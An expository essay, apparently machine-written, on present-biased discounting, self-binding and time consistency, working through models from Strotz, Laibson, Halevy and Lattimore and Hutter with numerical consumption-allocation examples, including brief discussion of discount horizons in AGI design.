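# Whose preferences are locked in when a present-biased agent binds itself

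## Present bias, successive selves and self-binding

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is near in time. A person with this bias may plan on Monday to start saving on Tuesday and then, on Tuesday, put it off until Wednesday, though she has learned nothing relevant since. Economists use the idea to explain procrastination, addiction and low savings. They have also studied a common remedy, self-binding or precommitment, in which a person fixes now what she will later do or want.

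An agent that binds itself thoroughly enough stops changing its plans. There is an argument that such an agent has only made permanent the preferences it happened to have at one moment, including its present bias, and has not come to care evenly about all future dates. The argument starts from how economists describe an agent's attitude to time.

### Discount weights

Suppose a plan gives an agent a benefit u₀ now, u₁ one period from now, u₂ two periods from now, and so on. In the usual model the agent values the plan at

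D(0)u₀ + D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + …

The numbers D(t) are its discount weights. D(0) equals 1, and if D(5) is 0.6, the agent counts a benefit five periods away at six tenths of what it would count now. Most of the literature works with three curves:

- exponential: D(t) = δᵗ, with δ between 0 and 1;
- hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting;
- beta-delta: the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …, with β below 1.

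An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same fraction for each additional period of delay. For a hyperbolic discounter, the fraction shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 1 and periods of one day, the first day of waiting removes half the value, while the step from the ninth day to the tenth removes about 9 percent of what remains. The beta-delta curve approximates this pattern with a single extra drop in value between now and all later periods. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson (1997) took the curve from a 1968 model of altruism between generations and applied it to conflict within one person.

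People's answers in experiments often look hyperbolic, with discount rates that fall as the delay grows. In one study reviewed in *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue 2002), Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers found no further decline in rates once they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. But the argument here doesn't depend much on how common present bias is, since it concerns what happens to an agent that has it.

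A curve of this shape makes an agent change plans only if it moves forward with time. This happens in sliding discounting, where the agent applies the same curve afresh each day, counting from that day. The alternative is to attach weights to calendar dates, so that they stay fixed as time passes. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrated the difference with the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. The weight he gives it changes as the day approaches if it depends on how near the date is, but not if it depends on the date being his birthday. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter with a discount rate of 10 percent a year until 2015 and 5 percent after that. His plans stay consistent because in 2014 he will still apply the same rates to the same years.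 They would conflict only if every year he applied the 10 percent rate to the next seven years.

### A change of mind between Monday and Tuesday

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example of an agent that weights a payoff t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between receiving 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday.

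| Judged on | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | wait for the 30 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | take the 16 |

On Monday the agent hopes that it will wait, but on Tuesday it does not, because the relative weight of the two dates has changed while the rewards have not. The agent gives Tuesday one and a half times as much weight as Wednesday when it compares them on Monday (1/2 against 1/3), and twice as much when it compares them on Tuesday (1 against 1/2). The later reward, 30, is 1.875 times the earlier one, 16. Any other pair of rewards with a ratio between 1.5 and 2 would produce the same change of mind.

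Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal. An exponential discounter compares 16δ with 30δ² on Monday, and 16 with 30δ on Tuesday. Dividing Monday's two numbers by δ gives Tuesday's, so its preference stays the same. With δ = 0.9 the agent prefers to wait on both days. With δ = 0.5 it prefers the 16 on both days (8 against 7.5 on Monday, 16 against 15 on Tuesday), which is impatient but consistent. Strotz proved that among sliding curves only the exponential one guarantees this consistency, and Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* extends the analysis to weights that change with the agent's age. None of this is evidence that agents actually discount exponentially. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the form in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

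### Naive and sophisticated agents

Since the agent's preferences on Monday and Tuesday conflict, economists commonly treat the agent at each moment as a separate decision-maker, called a time-slice or self, which controls what it does now and has to leave the rest to its successors. Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". Each self's choices depend heavily on what it believes about the later ones. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes the naive agent, which expects its later selves to share its present preferences, from the sophisticated agent, which knows that each later self will favour its own present.

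Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, gives an example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The agent can see only one film: an OK one today, worth 6, a good one next week, worth 10, or a great one in two weeks, worth 16. Discounted to today, these are worth 6, 5 and 8, so the naive agent plans to wait for the great film. A week later, the good film is worth 10 and the great one still only 8, so the agent sees the good one instead. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards and foresees that next week it would choose the good film over the great one. It therefore compares only 6 for today's film with 5 for next week's, and its foresight leads it to see the OK film, the worst of the three.

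Collins shows in *Commitment* that a non-refundable ticket to the great film would keep the agent to the plan, and that the sophisticated agent would buy one. The naive agent sees no need for a ticket. For this reason, O'Donoghue and Rabin count the demand for alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that people have some insight into their own bias.

The standard example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and live. He foresees that their song will make him want to jump overboard, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz opened his paper with this passage from the *Odyssey* and added everyday cases, including his own choice to draw his university salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest he gave up. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, Schelling writes that in such cases the person's preferences when she acts differ from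 those she had beforehand, and that she would have decided differently if she could have decided earlier and ruled out a change of mind.

Even sophisticated agents often do not bind themselves. Strotz put this down to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to give something up to keep their options open. In a later model by Laibson (2015), commitment arises only as a special case. For agents who cannot bind themselves, Strotz described an alternative he called consistent planning, in which the agent looks for the best plan among those its later selves will carry out.

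### Time consistency and temporal neutrality

An agent is time consistent if a plan it judges best now is one it will still judge best later, provided it learns nothing new. In Frederick and colleagues' formal definition, if two plans give the same thing today, the agent ranks them the same way today as it will tomorrow. This requires the agent's time-slices to agree, but they can agree on a plan that gives some of them much more than others.

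*Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) shows where self-binding fits in by separating three properties of preferences: stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two dated rewards, judged at one moment, stays the same when both rewards move by the same amount of time. They are time invariant if the agent judges rewards by their distance from now, not by calendar date, as in sliding discounting. Any two of the three properties imply the third. An agent with a hyperbolic curve does not have stationary preferences, so it cannot be consistent as long as the curve slides. To become consistent, it must either change the shape of the curve or stop it from sliding, and it can stop the sliding while keeping all its bias. Some people do seem to combine consistency with non-stationary preferences. In Halevy's experiments, students chose between a sum of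 money and a slightly different one a week later. At least half were time consistent, but only about three quarters of these made stationary choices.

Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, defines temporal neutrality as equal concern for all parts of a life, with no significance attached to the date of a benefit as such. A neutral agent may still discount a distant benefit because it is less certain, or spend more in the years when it can get more out of the money, but it may not discount a benefit merely because it comes later. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, and John Rawls both thought this was part of being rational. Scheffler, in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, quotes Rawls's phrase for it, "an impartial concern for all parts of our life", which is the sense of "impartial" used here. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, presents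 equal weight for all parts of our future as a claim that most people accept, even those who reject self-interest as a guide to action. However, *All in good time* (2026), a commentary on a recent book of Scheffler's, argues that there are fundamental reasons to reject neutrality.

An agent that is neutral at every moment gives every date the weight 1, so it is also consistent. But an agent can be consistent without being neutral. The exponential discounter with δ = 0.5, for example, never changes its mind, yet it always prefers 16 on Tuesday to 30 on Wednesday.

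### The argument

An early version of the central idea comes from abramdemski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. If a hyperbolic discounter could modify itself perfectly, the post runs, it would fix its curve to one point in time. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. One time-slice chooses the binding act.
2. That slice chooses by its own discount weights.
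3. So the act makes those weights permanent: all later selves keep them, attached to calendar dates (frozen weights).
4. The weights of a present-biased slice are unequal. So the agent gains time consistency without gaining temporal neutrality.

Suppose the agent in the Monday example freezes its weights on Monday at 1 for Monday, 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday. On Tuesday it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits, as planned. If it is instead offered 21 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, it values them at 10.5 and 10 and takes the 21. It would have made the same choice on Monday, so it is consistent, but a neutral agent would have waited for the 30.

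Each step can be disputed. Perhaps no single slice has to choose. The same post describes another way to become consistent, in which the present self gives in to its future preferences and adopts a constant discount rate. Strotz believed that parents and social pressure teach most people to plan at a constant rate, and that in some of them this training replaces the original discount curve.

It can seem true by definition that a slice chooses by its own weights. Miller and Yampolskiy, writing about AI systems that can rewrite their own preferences, argue that an agent cannot prefer its future preferences to its present ones, because it would then already have them. But discount weights may be only part of what a slice cares about. In a passage Brink quotes, Adam Smith's prudent man feels the pull of the present like anyone else but exerts himself to act as an impartial spectator would approve.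 If he could rewrite his weights, he might well make them equal. A defender of the argument can reply that his respect for the spectator was then among his preferences all along, and that his discount curve never fully described them. That reply preserves the second step, but it no longer follows that he would lock in the curve.

An agent that chooses by certain weights also needs more than a temporary constraint to make those weights permanent. Ulysses is tied to the mast for an afternoon, and once the crew unties him he discounts the future as he did before. To make its discount curve permanent, an agent has to change its later preferences or fix its entire plan. It can also choose when the binding starts, which Strotz thought decisive. He would trust a man to divide his resources among future years as long as the arrangement began a couple of years later, so that no immediate pleasure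 was at stake.

The weights in the example are unequal, but the inequality need not stay large. A beta-delta agent with δ = 1 gives the same weight to every date after today, so a binding that covers only those dates treats them alike. Under hyperbolic discounting the weights never become quite equal, though abramdemski observed that a curve fixed to one date flattens out over the rest of the agent's life.

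## What self-binding makes permanent

The agent in the Monday example became consistent by freezing its weights. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked which discount weights keep a reinforcement learning agent, one that chooses actions and receives rewards, from changing its plans. They proved that if a consistent agent values plans by adding up weighted rewards, its later selves must all use the weights of its first self, up to a change of scale.

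### When successive selves agree

Each self may have its own list of weights. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the self at date k gives to a reward at date t. Lattimore and Hutter require the selves to agree in every environment, whatever has happened so far. By their theorem, this holds if and only if for each later date k there is a number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ d₁(t) for every date t from k onwards.

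On Monday, the agent gives Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. A Tuesday self that gives Tuesday 1 and Wednesday 2/3 agrees with Monday's self about every trade-off between those two days, because both weights are twice the ones Monday's self gave them. A sliding discounter's Tuesday self instead gives them 1 and 1/2, which are not a multiple of Monday's weights, so it can disagree with Monday's self.

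Half of the proof is easy. If a later self multiplies all the weights by the same positive number, the value of every plan changes by that factor, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

The other half uses a choice between two rewards on different dates that the first self values equally. Monday's self is indifferent between 20 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, since 20 × 1/2 and 30 × 1/3 both equal 10. If the agent is consistent, Tuesday's self must be indifferent too. If it preferred the 20, raising the 30 by a small enough amount would make Monday's self prefer to wait without changing Tuesday's choice, so the two would disagree. Tuesday's self must therefore give Tuesday one and a half times the weight of Wednesday, just as Monday's self does.

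The same test works for any two dates. It also fixes a single multiplier for the whole list, because the pairs Tuesday–Wednesday and Wednesday–Thursday share Wednesday and so must have the same multiplier. Lattimore and Hutter explain the step geometrically. The weights (1/2, 1/3) are at right angles to the pair (20, −30), and in a plane all the lists at right angles to a given pair lie along one line.

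An agent whose earlier and later preferences conflict in some environments may never face a choice that exposes the conflict. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead have inconsistent weights, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that this seldom causes serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards that would expose the inconsistency.

Small departures from the rule do only small harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as the value that the first self loses, by its own weights, when later selves act on theirs. They prove an upper limit on this loss that depends on the total difference between the selves' weights, and they construct cases that come close to the limit. Rounding errors in an otherwise consistent list of weights therefore matter little. But the measure uses only the first self's weights, so it counts a later self's change of plan as a loss even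 if that self gains by its own weights.

### Why a sliding curve has to be exponential

In sliding discounting, today's self gives a reward t days away the weight D(t), and tomorrow's self gives it the weight D(t − 1). According to the theorem the two selves agree only if

D(t − 1) = α D(t) for every t from 1 onwards,

with the same α throughout. Since D(0) is 1, putting t = 1 into the equation gives α = 1/D(1). With δ as a name for D(1), the equation becomes D(t) = δD(t − 1), so the weights are 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on. This is exponential discounting, and it includes the neutral agent as the case δ = 1. Strotz had reached the same condition for sliding curves in continuous time: the curve of each self must be a positive multiple of the curve of every other.

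Halevy gives a short argument that does not assume the agent adds up weighted rewards. Suppose that on Monday the agent is indifferent between a small reward on Tuesday and a larger one on Wednesday. If it judges rewards only by how far away they are, then on Tuesday it will be indifferent between the small reward on Wednesday and the larger one on Thursday. If it is also consistent, it must already be indifferent between those two on Monday. So delaying both rewards by a day does not change its Monday preference between them. For an agent with discount weights, this means the weight falls by the same proportion with every extra day of delay.

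An agent that discounts exponentially at every moment can still reverse its preferences if its discount factor changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 it discounts by a factor of 0.95 per step, so the options are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75, so the options are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it prefers the 100. The preference reverses because the agent gives a reward at step 4 95 percent of the weight of one at step 3 when it plans at step 0, but only 75 percent when it reconsiders at step 1.

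### Any weights become consistent once frozen

By the theorem, an agent can also be made consistent by giving all its later selves any single list of weights, matched date by date. Every αₖ is then 1, so the condition holds. Lattimore and Hutter add that all consistent weights can be built this way, apart from changes of scale. The method works whether the list favours the present, favours the distant future, or gives weight only to even-numbered dates.

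An example from their paper shows that consistency is a weak requirement. An agent can collect one reward, at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and keeps rising towards 1. Suppose the agent gives full weight to the present step and the next, and none to later steps. At each step it prefers to wait for the next step's slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and collects nothing.

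If the agent's first self freezes these weights, the first two steps keep the weight 1 and all later steps keep the weight 0. The agent plans to collect 2/3 at the second step, and does so. It is now consistent, and indifferent to everything from the third step on. The unfrozen weights differ only in that the two ones move forward with time.

Hyperbolic weights can be consistent too, as the frozen Monday weights were. Rasmusen points out that someone who saw only an agent's hyperbolic curve at one moment could not tell whether the agent would be consistent.

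*Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2017) gives a less obvious case. At age t, the agent gives consumption at age s the weight t/s. So at 20 it gives consumption at ages 40 and 50 the weights 1/2 and 2/5, and at 30 it gives them 3/4 and 3/5. Both weights grow by a factor of 1.5, so the two selves agree on how to trade consumption at 40 against consumption at 50. Yet the agent discounts hyperbolically at every age. At 20 it gives consumption d years away the weight 1/(1 + d/20), and at 30 the weight 1/(1 + d/30). The curve flattens as the agent ages, at exactly the rate that keeps its plans unchanged.

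Drouhin credits the general rule for such cases to a 1976 paper by Burness. The weight must be the product of one factor that depends only on the decision date and another that depends only on the consumption date. In the example these are t and 1/s. Drouhin extends the rule to agents whose tastes also vary with the date, like Strotz with his birthday champagne. The decision date may raise or lower the value of everything together, but it may not change how the agent trades one date, or one amount, against another.

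Most older experiments asked people on a single date about rewards at various delays. Drouhin points out that discount rates that fall with delay are not evidence of inconsistency when all the answers were given on one date. Thaler's median answers could have come from people who attach fixed weights to calendar dates. To test for inconsistency, an experimenter has to question the same people again at a later date, as Halevy did.

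Time consistency restricts how an agent's selves relate to one another but not what they value. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity, which a frozen hyperbolic agent still lacks. Someone who agrees with him could still object to a frozen list of discount weights, but they would have to object to the weights themselves.

### The discount rate of a bound agent

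Models in continuous time usually describe impatience by a discount rate, which is the proportion by which the weight falls per unit of time. An agent bound at time 0 with the curve D keeps the weight D(s) for date s, so its discount rate at that date is

−D′(s)/D(s),

where D′(s) is the slope of the curve at s. This is the rate at which the agent, when it gets to s, will trade that moment against the moments just after it. An exponential curve, D(s) = e^(−ρs), gives the constant rate ρ. For the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + ks) the rate is k/(1 + ks). With k = 1 and time in years, that is 100 percent a year at the moment of binding, 50 percent a year later and 10 percent after nine years. Without the binding, the agent would start again from the top of the curve at every moment, and would always trade the present against the immediate future at 100 percent a year.

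Barro, in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, applies this to a household that decides how much to save. Its discount rate for a date at distance v is ρ + φ′(v), where ρ is a permanent rate and φ′(v) is extra impatience that fades with distance. If the household can commit itself at time τ to its entire path of consumption, then consumption at a later time t grows at the rate

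(r − ρ − φ′(t − τ))/θ,

where r is the interest rate at t and θ measures how strongly the household wants to keep its consumption even. The extra impatience depends on t − τ, the time since the commitment. In one of Barro's numerical illustrations, ρ is 2 percent a year and the extra impatience starts at 50 percent and decays at a rate of 0.5 a year. A household that bound itself with those preferences would discount at 52 percent a year at first, about 6 percent after five years and just over 2 percent after ten.

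The same term appears in Mbodji and Pirvu's investor model in *Portfolio Time Consistency and Utility Weighted Discount Rates* (2024). The equation for the investor's best committed plan contains the discount rate measured from t₀, the date of commitment. Mbodji and Pirvu note that each new starting date produces a different optimal plan.

### Dividing 120 units over four periods

A small example shows how much the binding changes. An agent has 120 units of a good to consume over four periods, numbered 0 to 3. It can keep whatever it doesn't consume, but the stock earns no interest. Consuming c units in a period gives it a benefit of ln c (the natural logarithm), so an extra unit is worth about 1/c, which is less the more the agent already consumes in that period. The agent has beta-delta weights with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so each self gives its own period a weight of 1 and every later period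 a weight of 1/2.

A self makes the best use of the stock by dividing it so that an extra unit is worth the same in every period, after discounting. In a period with weight w and consumption c, an extra unit is worth w/c, so consumption must be proportional to the weights. Each period's share of the stock is therefore its weight divided by the sum of the weights. This rule produces all four rows of the table.

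| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bound | 48 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Bound at period 0 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Bound at period 1 | 48 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Temporal neutrality | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An agent that never binds itself has the weights 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 in period 0, which add up to 2.5. It consumes 1/2.5 of the stock, or 48 units, and leaves 72. It would like its later selves to consume 24 each. But the self in period 1 has the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2, so it takes half of the 72 and leaves 36. The self in period 2 has the weights 1 and 1/2, so it takes two thirds of the 36, or 24 units, and leaves 12 for period 3.

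These figures would be the same if the agent foresaw all this. A sophisticated self in period 0 knows that later selves will consume certain fractions of whatever it leaves them. If it leaves R units and a later self consumes a fraction f of them, the benefit is ln(fR) = ln f + ln R. The present self can change only R, so the way later selves divide the rest does not affect how much it should leave. It maximises ln c + (3/2) ln(120 − c), which again gives c = 48.

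Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents with logarithmic benefits always save the same fraction of their wealth. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, show that this is a borderline case. Their model also has a fixed stock and no interest, but the value of an extra unit falls as 1/c^θ, so θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. The sophisticated agent saves more than the naive one when θ is above 1 and less when θ is below 1. This holds for any inconsistent discount weights, in every period except the last two. With another value of θ, the first row would therefore have two versions.

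If the agent binds itself in period 0, the self in that period divides the stock according to its own weights and makes the division final. It gets 48 units, and each later period gets 24. Freezing the weights instead of the amounts gives the same result, because the self in period 1 then has a weight of 1/2 for each of the three remaining periods and divides the remaining 72 units equally.

**Bound at period 1.** The self in period 0 is free and consumes 48 units, by the same reasoning as before. The self in period 1 then binds the agent. It gives periods 1, 2 and 3 weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so it takes 36 of the remaining 72 units and leaves 18 for each of the last two periods.

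**Temporal neutrality.** All four weights are equal, so each period gets a quarter of the stock.

Period 0 gets 48 units whether or not its self binds the agent. Binding at period 0 moves 12 units from period 1 to period 3. The period-0 self thereby stops the period-1 self from favouring period 1, while keeping the full benefit of favouring period 0. Because β is 1/2, period 0 gets twice as much as any later period under binding, and 18 units more than it would get under a neutral division.

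With the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 instead, an agent bound at period 0 would consume 57.6, 28.8, 19.2 and 14.4 units, so consumption would also be unequal across the periods after the first.

Frozen weights also determine choices that nobody planned for. Suppose the agent unexpectedly receives 30 more units at the start of period 1 and so has 102. It consumes 34 in each remaining period if it is bound by the weights of period 0, but 51, 34 and 17 if it has never been bound. An agent that had fixed only the amounts would have no instructions for the extra 30. It is therefore more accurate to say that thorough self-binding makes the weights permanent than that it makes a plan permanent.

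### Which moment does the binding

An agent that binds itself at period 0 and one that binds itself at period 1 are both consistent from then on. Each carries out its plan to the end, and its later selves' weights are multiples of the binding self's weights. But for periods 1, 2 and 3, the agent bound at period 0 has the weights 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, while the agent bound at period 1 has 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so the two agents will disagree on some choices for as long as those periods last, even though they began with the same curve and the same stock and differ only in when they bound themselves. The theorem gives no reason to favour either agent, because it holds for any list of weights.

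A binding contract uses the weights of the self that signs it, even if it takes effect later. If the self in period 0 signs a contract that starts in period 1, that self will choose 24, 24 and 24 for the periods covered. If the self in period 1 signs it instead, that self will choose 36, 18 and 18. Strotz saw both kinds of commitment in everyday life. Some people go into debt for an immediate pleasure, which commits them to a plan that heavily favours the present. Others contract to save a fixed sum each month. He thought that their division among future dates follows the lower, flatter part of the discount curve, and that the commitment prevents a very unequal division once those dates arrive.

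In Barro's model the household commits itself at the current time, a date he calls arbitrary. He argues that if households could make permanent commitments, they would probably have made them long ago, perhaps in the infinite past. The extra impatience φ′ would then have faded away before the period under study began, and the household would discount at the constant rate ρ throughout, like an ordinary exponential discounter. It would still not weigh all dates equally unless ρ were zero.

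In the four-period example, a binding made one period earlier is enough to produce the neutral division. A self in period −1 gives periods 0 to 3 a weight of 1/2 each, so if it could fix how the 120 units are divided among them, it would choose 30 for each. This depends on the self in period −1 being unable to consume any of the stock. If it could, its weights for periods −1 to 3 would be 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and it would take 40 units and leave 20 for each later period.

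## How the bound agent behaves later, and how far it is from impartial

A present-biased agent gives extra weight to the present, whichever moment that is. When the agent binds itself, the extra weight stays on the binding date, which soon lies in the past. After that date, the agent has no special interest in whatever moment it has reached, so self-binding does not literally freeze its present bias.

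Suppose the agent from the Monday example froze its weights at 1/(1 + t), with t counted in days from the binding. Ten years later, on day 3,650, it gives that day a weight of 1/3651 and the next day a weight of 1/3652. It no longer acts impulsively, and will give up a payment of 30 today for 30.01 tomorrow. Had it never bound itself, it would require more than 60.

The weight of 1 is still on the agent's list, but it no longer affects the agent's choices. In their proofs, Lattimore and Hutter ignore the weights that a self gives to dates before its own, since its choices can't change past rewards. Only the relative weights of the remaining dates affect what the agent does, and these differ greatly from one starting curve to another.

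### One favoured date

The simplest case is a beta-delta agent with δ = 1. With β = 1/2, its frozen weights are 1 for the binding date and 1/2 for every later date. On the binding date it prefers 16 immediately to 30 a day later, because it values the 30 at only 15. From the next day on, it always takes the larger reward, however long the wait, because all the dates it can still affect have the same weight.

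Halving every weight does not change an agent's choices, so from that day on the bound agent acts exactly as a temporally neutral agent would in the same position. The two agents differ only in where they start, because the binding self has already taken its extra share. In the four-period example, it consumed 48 units and left 24 for each later period.

### A curve that flattens

A hyperbolic agent favours more than one date. The weights it locked in keep falling for as long as it exists, but more and more slowly, which is the flattening that abramdemski described.

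After n years, the bound agent's discount rate is k/(1 + kn), which equals 1/(n + 1/k). If k is large, this is about 1/n per year, or 10 percent a year after ten years, 2 percent after fifty and 1 percent after a century. The steepness of the original curve barely affects these figures. After ten years, an agent with k = 1 per year discounts at 9.1 percent a year, and one with k = 1 per day, which is 365 times as steep, discounts at 10.0 percent.

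Over longer spans the agent is still far from neutral. Its weights halve each time the period since the binding doubles, so ten years after the binding it counts a benefit at year 20 about half as much as an immediate one, and at year 100 it discounts a benefit at year 200 by the same proportion. Drouhin's agent, which at age t gives consumption at age s the weight t/s, follows the same pattern, but with age instead of time since the binding.

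abramdemski proposed this flattening as a rough explanation of why people seem to grow out of hyperbolic discounting. Because people dislike being inconsistent, they stick to plans they made earlier, which has some of the effect of fixing the curve to one date. In the comments abramdemski half withdrew the idea, since the evidence under discussion suggested that people's discounting was hardly inconsistent to begin with. The arithmetic holds for any agent that does freeze such a curve, whatever the truth about people.

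Hyperbolic weights also do not add up to a finite total. With weights of 1/(1 + t), where t is in days, the first day has a weight of 1 and the next three days have a combined weight of 1.08. The million days after the first, or about 2,700 years, have a combined weight of 13.4. The agent would therefore turn down 10 on the first day to get 1 on each of those million days. A long enough future can outweigh any advantage at the start.

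But the total grows very slowly. For a neutral agent, a hundred later days together count a hundred times as much as the first. The hyperbolic agent would need more than 10⁴³ later days for them to count that much. If it divided a fixed stock over the first day and the million days after it, with the logarithmic benefits used earlier, it would consume about 7 percent of the stock on the first day. The last day would get about 7 percent of what it would get from a neutral agent.

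Because these weights have an infinite total, an agent that uses them gives infinite value both to a reward of 1 every day for ever and to a reward of 2 every day for ever, so it cannot tell which is better by adding up weighted rewards. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this problem by considering only environments where expected rewards shrink fast enough for the weighted total to be finite. They also mention a modified curve, 1/(1 + kt)ᵖ with p above 1, whose weights have a finite total.

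On the modified curve, the discount rate still falls towards zero, at about p/n per year after n years. Yet the first day can now outweigh all later days combined. With p = 2 and k = 1 per day, all later days have a combined weight of 0.64, against 1 for the first day. With p = 1.1, their combined weight is 9.6. So an agent can become arbitrarily patient between neighbouring days and still give most of the total weight to the day on which it bound itself.

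### A horizon that stops moving

Lattimore and Hutter's agent that kept waiting for a larger reward always looked the same number of steps ahead, which they call a constant horizon. Freezing that horizon gives the agent what they call a fixed lifetime, meaning it does not care about anything after a set date.

Binding can take such an agent further from neutrality. Suppose it has 120 units to divide over four periods and looks only two periods ahead, counting the present one. If it never binds itself, it consumes half of its remaining stock in each of the first three periods, because it sees only one more period in which to consume, and finishes the rest in the fourth. Its consumption is then 60, 30, 15 and 15. If it binds itself at the start, it consumes 60 in each of the first two periods and leaves nothing for the last two. Without binding, the last two periods get something because the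 agent's horizon moves forward to include them before the stock runs out.

In *Against Discount Rates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes would-be designers of artificial general intelligence who cut off its planning at a thousand years because their mathematics cannot handle an infinite future. He objects that such a system would willingly do something that makes the galaxy explode, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later. If the horizon moves forward with time, an explosion 1,001 years away will fall within it in a couple of years, and the system will then want to prevent it if it still can, whereas a system whose horizon stays fixed at the original date never will.

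One commenter thought a limited horizon less dangerous than this, because a system that tries to give people what they want will know that people in the year 1000 do not want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, and will act on their behalf. This gives some protection beyond the horizon, but only through the wishes of people who live before it. Once the horizon has passed, nobody's wishes count. The agent's weights then make all plans equally good, and in Lattimore and Hutter's model an arbitrary rule breaks the tie. An agent that outlasts its horizon would go on acting, although the phrase "fixed lifetime" suggests that it is gone by then.

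Another comment on the post describes an agent that gives full weight to the coming year, half weight to the following 99 years, and none to anything later. The commenter wrote that such an agent, if it could modify itself, would want to replace the moving "now" in its discounting with the date of the modification. It would favour the first year after that date, treat the next 99 years alike, and then stop caring about the world.

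For each of several starting curves, the table shows the weight a bound agent gives a benefit a century away, where the same benefit received immediately has a weight of 1. It lists this weight on the binding date and a hundred years later.

| Frozen curve | Judged on the binding date | Judged 100 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-delta, β = 1/2, δ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Beta-delta, β = 1/2, δ = 0.95 a year | 0.003 | 0.006 |
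| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per year | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Horizon of 150 years | 1 | 0 |
| Temporal neutrality | 1 | 1 |

All of these agents are time consistent. The first ends up neutral about every date it can still affect. The hyperbolic agent becomes more neutral but never fully so. The agent with the horizon looks neutral about the coming century when it binds itself, but a hundred years later it has no concern for a benefit a century away. The argument's fourth step therefore stands, since consistency does not guarantee neutrality. But a bound agent doesn't necessarily stay as biased as it was. How close it comes to neutrality depends on the discount curve it started with.

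### Whether the bias is spent once

Someone who hopes that self-binding will cure an agent's present bias can accept all this and still reply that the bias takes effect only once. The binding self takes more than its share, but from then on the agent treats its remaining dates evenly. Over a long life, one self-indulgent moment at the beginning hardly matters.

This reply is very strong for the beta-delta agent with δ = 1. With β = 1/2 and logarithmic benefits as before, an agent that has 3,000 units to divide over 100 periods and binds itself in the first period consumes 59.4 units in that period and 29.7 in each of the others. A neutral agent would consume 30 in each period, so each later period loses only 1 percent of its neutral share, compared with 20 percent in the four-period example. If the agent never binds itself, its consumption falls steadily from 59.4 units in the first period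 to 0.6 in the last.

The binding self's advantage is also limited. If T periods follow its own, it takes a fraction 1/(1 + βT) of the stock, which is always less than 1/β times a neutral share. With β = 1/2, it takes less than twice the neutral share.

The reply is much weaker if δ is below 1. Such an agent is an ordinary exponential discounter from the first period after the binding onward. Binding removes the extra drop between now and later but leaves the steady discounting, like the permanent rate ρ that remains in Barro's household. Yudkowsky calculates that discounting at a steady 5 percent a year makes it worth saving one person from torture today even if 168 people are tortured a century later as a result. A bound agent with δ = 0.95 would accept that exchange in the first century after the binding and still accept it in the fiftieth.

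PhilGoetz (2011), in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, extends the same idea to an imagined civilisation that spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light. The benefits available each year grow roughly with the square of the time elapsed, while the weight on them halves every ten years. He calculated that the first ten years would hold about 97 percent of the total value. A commenter, Dreaded_Anomaly, found 3.3 percent, which is what the integral gives. The correction makes little difference in the long run, because about 99.99 percent of the value still falls within the first 200 years. Frozen hyperbolic weights reverse the result. They fall only as 1/t, more slowly than the benefits grow, so each year counts for more than the one before for as long as the growth lasts.

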